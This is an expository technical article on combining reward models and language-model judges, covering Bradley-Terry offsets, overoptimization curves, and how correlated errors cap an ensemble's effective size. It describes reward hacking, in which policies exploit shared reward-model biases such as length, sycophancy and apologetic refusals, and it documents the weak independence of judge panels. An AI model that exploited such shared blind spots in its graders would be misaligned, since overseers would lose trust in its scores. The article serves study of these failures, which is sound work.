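# Combining reward models whose errors are correlated

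## Reward models and what goes wrong when they are optimized

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people would judge better. Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model by trial and error requires a judgment of every answer it tries. They therefore collect a limited set of human or AI judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of further judgments. The language model that they then train, or simply draw answers from, is called the policy.

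Reward models make errors, and a policy trained to maximize a reward model's score shifts toward answers the model scores too high. One common defense is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and a rule combines their scores into one. Developers hope that when one member scores a bad answer too high, the others will not. But they often fit all the members to the same comparisons and start them from the same pretrained network, so the members tend to make the same mistakes. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how correlated its members' errors are.

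### Fitting scores to comparisons

In the usual procedure labellers do not hand out scores. They see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. The reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, to which developers add a final layer that outputs a single number. What connects the numbers to the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. With r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, the formula reads

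P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the average log probability that the formula assigns to the labellers' choices.

Reward models are far from perfect at predicting human preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. On held-out pairs, the models agreed with the human choice 66% to 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another in only 60% to 75% of cases.

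The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose one reward model scores a pair of answers 3 and 1, and a second model scores the same pair −4 and −6. Both models imply an 88% chance that the first answer is preferred, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. In general, adding a constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Accidents of initialization and training determine the constant.

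These constants are harmless for a single reward model but can ruin an ensemble, depending on the rule used to combine the scores. In the example above, the second model scores seven points lower on this prompt, so unless the models disagree by more than seven points about some answer, the minimum is always the second model's score and the first model has no effect. On another prompt the roles may be reversed. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum and the median are meaningless as long as the constants differ. The spread of the scores is also distorted, since it includes the gap between the constants, which has nothing to do with the quality of any answer. The plain average avoids the problem because the average of several constants is just another constant.

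Their remedy is an extra term in the fitting objective. For each pair in the training data it penalizes the squared sum of the two scores:

maximize: average log-likelihood − η × average of [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and η a small positive weight. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but it should be subtracted because the objective is a likelihood to maximize. Adding a constant C to both scores changes their sum by 2C but doesn't change the likelihood, so the penalty can fix the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined. It pulls both models in the example toward scores of +1 and −1. TRL, a widely used training library, includes the term as an option. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation recommends a weight of 0.01, but the option is off by default, so anyone building an ensemble with the library has to switch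 it on. Subtracting each model's overall average score is a weaker fix because it removes one offset per model but leaves the offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Reward models fitted to labels on single answers, such as a mark for factual accuracy, don't have this free constant and so need neither fix.

### Two ways of using the score

The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of answers, and researchers measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

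For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. If no two answers tie, the rank of a random answer, written as a fraction u, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density over the best answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per prompt. Generating and scoring many answers takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues report about 700 GPU-hours for 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

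Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which much of the literature had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, as with long free-form text.

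The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), lets the policy generate answers, scores them, and makes small repeated updates that favor high scores. Developers usually add a KL penalty, so that training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its old probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this closed form as the starting point for a training method without a separate reward model. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7; with β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A small β therefore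 makes the policy depend heavily on the scores being right. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the penalty does not correct wrong scores. It also restrains the policy just as strongly where the scores are accurate.

### Overoptimization

By 2020, several groups had noticed that a policy's reward model score could keep rising while people liked its answers less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first to measure this effect systematically, and most later experiments on ensembles borrow its design. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. In each pair of answers, the one the gold model scored higher was always labelled as better. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held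 out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, peaked and then fell, which is the pattern they named overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple curves described the gold score:

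best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimization helps early on, and b is the rate at which it becomes harmful. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and has lost the whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The reinforcement learning curve has infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers did not trust it near that point. They tested the best-of-n curve more strictly, choosing its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then finding that it held up to n = 60,000.

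Larger proxy reward models let the policy be optimized further and reach a higher gold score, though the score still eventually fell. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit all proxy sizes, and only b shrank as the proxy grew. More training comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

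Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the curve of gold score against KL divergence. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, so they compared it to early stopping, but they warned that the result might depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score.

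Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent noise in the proxy score cannot fully explain the decline. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, expected quality would rise by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, or one half if quality and noise have equal variances. Expected quality would therefore rise more slowly than the score, but it would not level off or fall.

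The study is four years old and its models are small by present standards, but later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) documents it for scores based on written grading criteria, where gold performance on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. The original study found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and found that the highest attainable gold score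 grows like the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for their smallest proxies. Under either fit, returns diminish quickly, so collecting more data of the same kind reduces overoptimization only slowly.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in their design that matters for ensembles, which is that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Their gold model and their proxies came from the same family of language models. An error that a proxy shares with the gold model counts as quality in such an experiment, so the measured damage may understate what human judges would see.

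### Which part of a score can change the winner

Take an ensemble with J members. The score that member j gives to answer y can be split into three terms:

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + cⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y)

The first term, q, is the true quality of the answer. The second, cⱼ, is the constant that the Bradley-Terry fit leaves free, which depends on the member and the prompt but not on the answer. The third is the error. Requiring the error to average zero over the starting policy's answers to the prompt makes the split unique, because anything a member adds equally to the scores of all those answers then belongs to cⱼ.

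When member j scores two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, the constant cⱼ cancels out of the difference between the scores, which equals the difference in quality plus the difference in error. If A has quality 2.0 and B has quality 1.5, and the member's errors are −0.3 for A and +0.4 for B, the scores are 1.7 + cⱼ and 1.9 + cⱼ. The worse answer wins whatever the constant is, because the difference in error, 0.7, is larger than the difference in quality, 0.5. Best-of-n relies only on such comparisons, so a constant cannot affect which answer it returns. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, concludes that selecting by a reward model that is off by a constant and otherwise perfect cannot systematically lower true quality, however many answers one draws.

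The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the closed form above, the constant multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, exp(cⱼ(x)/β), and the rescaling cancels it. *Direct Preference Optimization* states more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. In actual training, a large constant can make the updates noisier and learning less stable, which is one reason practitioners center their scores, but it does not change the optimal policy.

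An error that varies with the answer can change which answer scores highest, but it doesn't always. If a member's error is proportional to quality, positive for good answers and negative for bad ones, the ranking stays the same. Errors do harm when they favor a feature other than quality, such as length or a confident tone, and the policy can produce more of that feature. Averaging the members' scores leaves q unchanged, combines the constants into one, and averages the errors eⱼ, so its benefit depends entirely on how far those errors cancel.

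## How much averaging helps when errors are correlated

Error correlation measures how closely two members' errors rise and fall together. For one prompt, each member's error averages zero over many answers from the starting policy, so the correlation between the errors of members j and k is the average of eⱼeₖ over those answers, divided by the product of the two errors' standard deviations. The average of this correlation over all pairs of members is ρ. Averaging the members reduces the errors as much as if they were independent when ρ = 0, and not at all when ρ = 1.

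### What error correlation is not

Two good reward models give similar scores because both track quality, so a high correlation between their scores is not in itself a bad sign. Suppose that quality varies across answers with variance τ², that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors are unrelated to quality. The correlation between two members' scores is then

(τ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

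The scores of two reward models correlate at 0.8 if quality has four times the variance of the errors and the errors are independent. They also correlate at 0.8 if quality and errors have equal variance and the errors correlate at 0.6. Averaging helps a great deal in the first case and rather little in the second, so the score correlation alone is not enough to predict how much averaging will help.

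*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward by a different correlation, the one between the proxy and the true reward over a base policy's behavior. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people usually drive. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's, and in the settings studied, the correlation broke down under optimization. A high correlation with the truth is desirable, unlike a high correlation between members' errors, and neither determines the other. For example, if quality and error have equal variances, each member correlates at 0.71 with true quality whether or not its errors resemble the other members'. Optimization may change the error correlation too, so a value of ρ measured on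 the starting policy's answers may not hold for a trained policy's answers.

The rate at which two models give the same verdict is also misleading because it depends on their accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are. Two models that each pick the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of pairs. Two models that are each right only 60% of the time can also agree on 82% of pairs, but they must then both be wrong on 31% of pairs, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. The correlation between one model being right and the other being right (the phi coefficient) is zero for the first two models and 0.63 for the second two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. That works for multiple-choice questions, but a comparison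 of two answers has only one wrong option, so the count would always be 100%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a chance-adjusted measure based on the overlap in mistakes.

### The variance of the average error

Let all J members have error variance σ². The square of the average error contains J² products of errors, divided by J². In J of them a member's error multiplies itself, with average σ². In the other J(J − 1) two different members' errors multiply, with average ρσ². The variance of the average error is therefore

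(1/J²)[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ)

The same expression equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. The second term comes from the individual errors and shrinks toward zero as the ensemble grows. The first term, the variance of the shared error, doesn't depend on J, so adding members cannot bring the variance below ρσ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which splits a score into quality, offset and error as above, proves the formula and describes it as familiar. The formula depends only on the average correlation, so it still holds when some pairs are near-duplicates and others are nearly independent. A negative ρ would reduce the variance even more than independence does, but ρ cannot fall below −1/(J − 1), which is −0.25 for five members, because the variance would then be negative.

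Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of models:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.6, averaging five models leaves 68% of one model's error variance, the same as averaging 1.47 independent models. Averaging 25 leaves 61.6%, equivalent to 1.62 independent models, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 1/0.6, or 1.67. The standard deviation of the error falls even less, by 18% with five models, 22% with 25, and always less than 23%. If true quality varies as much as one model's error, averaging five models raises the score's correlation with true quality from 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.91 if their errors were independent.

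The effective number for other values of ρ:

| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 7.35 | 3.05 | 1.62 | 1.11 |
| no limit | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

Lowering the correlation between models' errors soon helps more than adding models. Averaging two models with ρ = 0.2 leaves 60% of one model's error variance, while models with ρ = 0.6 only approach 60% as their number grows without limit. Going from J models to J + 1 removes σ²(1 − ρ)/(J(J + 1)), so at ρ = 0.6 the second model removes 20% of one model's variance, the third 6.7% and the fifth 2%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to derive a stopping rule, which is to add models until the next one's reduction is worth less than its cost. The best number of models then grows roughly with the square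 root of (1 − ρ)/cost, so cutting the cost of running each model to a quarter only doubles the number worth running.

The formula comes from survey sampling. People in the same household or school tend to give similar answers, so interviewing twenty of them provides less information than interviewing twenty strangers. In his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, Leslie Kish called the resulting increase in variance the design effect. For groups of m people with correlation ρ inside a group, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), which is the denominator of the effective number. It reports that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.2 in practice. Even at 0.2, a seminar group of twenty students has a design effect of 4.8 and counts as about four independent students. A survey researcher can respond by visiting more schools, but an ensemble whose members all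 come from the same comparisons and the same pretrained network is more like a single school, and adding members is like interviewing more of its students.

The effective number measures how much averaging improves on a single member, not how accurate the ensemble is. Five models with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2 have an effective number of 2.8, and their average has an error variance of 0.36. Five individually more accurate models with σ² = 0.4 and ρ = 0.7 have an effective number of only 1.3, but their average has an error variance of 0.30. Choosing the ensemble with the higher effective number would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

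### Unequal members and unequal weights

Reward models rarely have equal error variances. For J models, the covariance matrix Σ is the J × J table with each model's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the entries in Σ divided by J². Afrin and Shihab extend the effective number to this case by dividing the average of the models' error variances by the variance of the average error.

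If one model has error variance 1, another has error variance 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is 1.2 and the average of the two models has error variance (1 + 4 + 2.4)/4 = 1.85. The mean of the two models' variances is 2.5, so the effective number of models is 2.5/1.85, or 1.35. The average has a lower error variance than that mean, but a higher one than the first model alone.

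Unequal weights can avoid this loss. The weights should add up to one, so that true quality enters the combined score unchanged. Among such weights, the smallest error variance comes from

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of J ones. At these weights every member's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one member's covariance were lower, moving some weight to it would reduce the variance further. Forecasters have used this idea for decades: the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 derived the best weights for pairs of forecasts.

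Unequal weights can help only when the models' error variances or correlations differ. Otherwise, equal weights are best, and the error variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ². Suppose three models each have error variance 1, the errors of two of them correlate at 0.9, and the errors of each of those two correlate at 0.3 with the third model's. The best weights are 0.26 for each of the two similar models and 0.48 for the third. These weights reduce the error variance to 63.7% of a single model's, compared with 66.7% for equal weights.

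For two models, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the weight on the first as

(σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

with σ₁₂ for the covariance. The paper restricts the weight to lie between 0 and 1. Without that restriction, the models with variances 1 and 4 get weights of 1.08 and −0.08. The second weight is negative because the weaker model contains an exaggerated version of the error they share, and subtracting a little of it cancels some of the first model's error. This happens whenever the covariance exceeds the smaller variance. The benefit here is tiny, a variance of 0.985 instead of 1. The cost could be large, since a policy trained on the combined score would earn reward for answers that the second model dislikes. Requiring nonnegative weights puts all the weight on the first model in this case.

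These calculations assume that Σ is known. In practice, developers must estimate it from answers whose true quality they know, and it has 15 separate entries for five models and 325 for twenty-five. Estimation errors distort the weights more when the models' errors are highly correlated, because the denominator in the two-model formula is then a small difference between much larger numbers. Suppose two models each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so the best weights are one half each. If a small sample gives variances of 0.85 and 1.15 and the correct covariance of 0.9, the formula returns weights of 1.25 and −0.25. The true error variance with those weights is 1.06, compared with 1 for either model alone and 0.95 for equal weights. If the errors were independent, the same mistakes in the variances would move the first weight only from 0.50 to 0.58.

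Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts beat weights that are better in theory, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports work by Smith and Wallis showing that estimated weights are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. It also cites Elliott's result that the largest possible gain from optimal weights is often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) adds that when the weights are uncertain, the combination is not guaranteed to beat even the individual forecasts.

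Afrin and Shihab tried covariance weights on five reward models and judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, and each combining rule picked one answer per problem. They kept the weights nonnegative and estimated the covariance matrix with shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward a simpler matrix. The weighted score picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and the plain mean for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for the covariance weights.

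### Voting and Condorcet's theorem

Members can also vote on which of two answers is better, with the majority deciding. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter picks the correct option with probability p, independently of the others. Adding voters makes a correct decision more likely if p is above one half, with the probability approaching 1 as the group grows, and less likely if p is below one half. With p = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of twenty-five 98%.

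Independence here means that one voter's mistake tells nothing about whether the next voter will make it too. To see what happens without it, give voter j a hidden score

m + √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξⱼ

and let the voter be right when the score is positive. U and the ξⱼ are independent standard normal variables. All voters share U, each has its own ξⱼ, and m sets how often a single voter is right. In a very large group the ξⱼ average out, so the majority is right exactly when m + √ρ·U is positive. Chen gives the resulting error rate, Φ(−m/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and credits it to earlier work. If each voter errs 30% of the time and ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of voters still errs 25% of the time.

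The effective number also applies to votes if ρ is the phi coefficient between right-or-wrong marks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, finds that nine language-model judges have an effective number of 2.18. Kohli prefers phi to Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, because kappa depends on both how often judges err and how strongly their errors are correlated. But phi is smaller than the correlation between the underlying scores. For two voters who each err half the time, a correlation of 0.6 between normally distributed underlying scores yields a phi of 0.41. Putting 0.41 into the formula for averaged scores would give a ceiling of 2.4 models instead of the correct 1.67.

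Unequal accuracy hurts majority votes as it hurts averages. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 language models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. The vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Chen then compared three votes from different models of similar accuracy, whose errors correlated at 0.42, with three votes from repeated answers by the single best model, whose errors correlated at 0.80. The different models' vote was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the data, by 2.7 points on average. On a mathematics test the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Lower error correlation therefore probably helps voters of similar accuracy, but only by a few points.

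### When every member is wrong at once

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the members are wrong together. Chen shows this with three models that are each wrong half the time. Separate coin flips decide whether models A and B err. If C errs exactly when only one of A and B does, the three are never all wrong, because two err on three quarters of the questions and none err on the rest. If C instead errs exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, all three err on a quarter of the questions and only one errs on the rest. If a third coin flip decides whether C errs, all three err on an eighth of the questions. Any two models are independent in each case, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the variance formula gives the same result.

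Across the versions, the majority vote is wrong on 75% of the questions when the three models never all fail, on 50% when they are fully independent, and on 25% when all three fail together on a quarter of them. Knowing every pairwise correlation is therefore not enough to work out how often all the models fail together or how accurate the vote is. Chen points out that the mathematics is old and applies to any group of three or more.

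If all the models are wrong on a fraction β of problems, any method that returns one of their answers can be right on at most a fraction 1 − β. Chen measured β for 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with one shared normal factor, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%. Fitting each pair's correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The one-factor model's underestimate grew with the size of the group, from nothing for pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

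Chen's explanation is that there are some questions every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of questions, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions, while ten models all fail on 5.0%, and adding more models, even a thousand, leaves that rate at 5.0%. If the errors instead followed a Gaussian model with the same pairwise correlation, the rate of joint failure would keep falling toward zero as the group grew.

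The counts behind these estimates are small, and the 95% interval for the mathematics figure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure. To guard against that, Chen's second test, on 63 programming problems, kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader, and all 18 models still failed on five of them. Question format made a large difference. On 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of language models grade the free answers, all 18 models failed on 10 of 79. With options to choose from, some model in a large group is likely to guess correctly, which makes joint failure rare but doesn't show which model to believe.

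Chen's models answer questions rather than score answers, so the percentages do not transfer to reward models. The corresponding failure in reward models occurs when every member of the ensemble scores the worse of two answers higher. The mean, the median, the minimum and any weighted average without negative weights then also give the worse answer the higher score. This can happen even when ρ is low.

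## Where shared errors come from and how large they are

Reward models fitted to the same comparisons from the same pretrained network usually differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. Adding more models to the ensemble reduces errors caused by the seed, but it cannot remove errors that come from the comparisons, the base model or the training method, because every model shares them.

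### Biased labels and misleading features

If labelers tend to pick the more confident of two answers even when that answer is wrong, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward confidence, and so will every other model fitted to those choices. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the estimate of this bias more precise but doesn't remove it.

Other labeling errors, such as careless slips and differences in taste, partly cancel when many people label. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that some annotators value detailed explanations while others prefer strict refusals. But members fitted to the same comparisons also fit the same slips, so adding members doesn't help here either. Giving each member its own comparisons would make the errors from slips differ between members, but each member would have less data if the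 labeling budget is fixed.

AI labelers have biases too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four model families it tested favored answers from their own family, and links much of the effect to the probability that the judge assigns to the text. When a developer labels a whole dataset with one such model, every reward model trained on that dataset can learn the labeler's preference. Using labelers from several families would dilute the preference.

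When the better answers are usually also longer, even accurate labels don't show whether length or quality earned the preference. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. Among the safety prompts, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds that an answer was the preferred one by up to 161. A didactic opening phrase predicted preference among the mathematics prompts, as did markdown headers among the factual ones. Some of these features predict preference for good reason, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. But a reward model that learns the apologetic phrasing instead of the reason for refusing will also reward needless refusals. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so ensemble members with different seeds are likely to learn the same ones,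 and adding members would not help. It would help to add comparisons in which the longer or more apologetic answer is the worse one.

These biases persist in good reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, three of them from a single training pipeline applied to different base models. It found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, which is a preference for answers that flatter or agree with the user. It also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order in which answers appear.

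Researchers have begun to automate the search for such biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open model, Skywork-V2-8B, often gives higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six suspected biases from only 50 pairs of answers scored with another model, RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data aimed at the suspected biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance. A bias found in one model may not be present in others, but a developer could test for it by adding the suspect feature to a set of answers and checking whether every member's scores rise.

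### The common base model

Reward models keep biases from pretraining even after they are fine-tuned on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and also appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to the same words.

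Published reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then held steady without closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also remained far apart, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

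Neither tilt is an error in itself, since people disagree about whether love or freedom is greater. But the experiment shows that reward models trained on identical comparisons still keep a trace of their base model in their scores. Averaging an all-Llama ensemble preserves this trace because every member shares it, whereas opposite tilts partly cancel in a mixed ensemble. It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary answers, because the main tests used one-word answers and only a few dimensions of value. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with different pretraining seeds, which a later section describes, also suggests that the base model affects the scores.

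### Answers unlike any in the data

Comparisons determine the scores only for answers that resemble those in the data. For other answers, the score depends on how the network extends the patterns it has learned, and similar networks extend them in similar ways. For example, three ensemble members might learn to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per 100 words. That is about right for the training answers, none of which is longer than 300 words. If true quality stops rising at that length, the members overrate a 1,000-word answer by 6.3, 7.0 and 7.7 points. Their average is 7.0 points too high, and adding a hundred more members of the same kind would barely change it.

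These members make only small errors on the training answers, so the developer would not discover the problem by testing them on similar held-out comparisons. Members with other architectures might extrapolate differently, but their errors still might not cancel. Training on labels for 1,000-word answers would correct all the members at once.

### How often language models err together

Most measurements of shared error concern language-model judges, which are general-purpose models that researchers prompt to grade or compare answers. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to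 36% of the pairs. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.39, which gives the 2.18 effective votes mentioned earlier. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 pairs, they all gave the same wrong label.

To measure how this correlation affects accuracy, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers, it had 1.99, and the best judge was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the panel. Rewording the prompt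 changed almost nothing, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation on the first dataset to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same family correlated at 0.44 and pairs from different families at 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

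A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of task and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. To improve smaller panels, they started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, while the judges they replaced ranked in the top six but largely duplicated one another. Model family had a larger effect in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the panel was worth 2.6 effective votes overall.

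The broadest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covers 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

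In a regression on the characteristics of each pair of models, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more of this agreement on the Hugging Face questions, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. Models from different companies can also be connected. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

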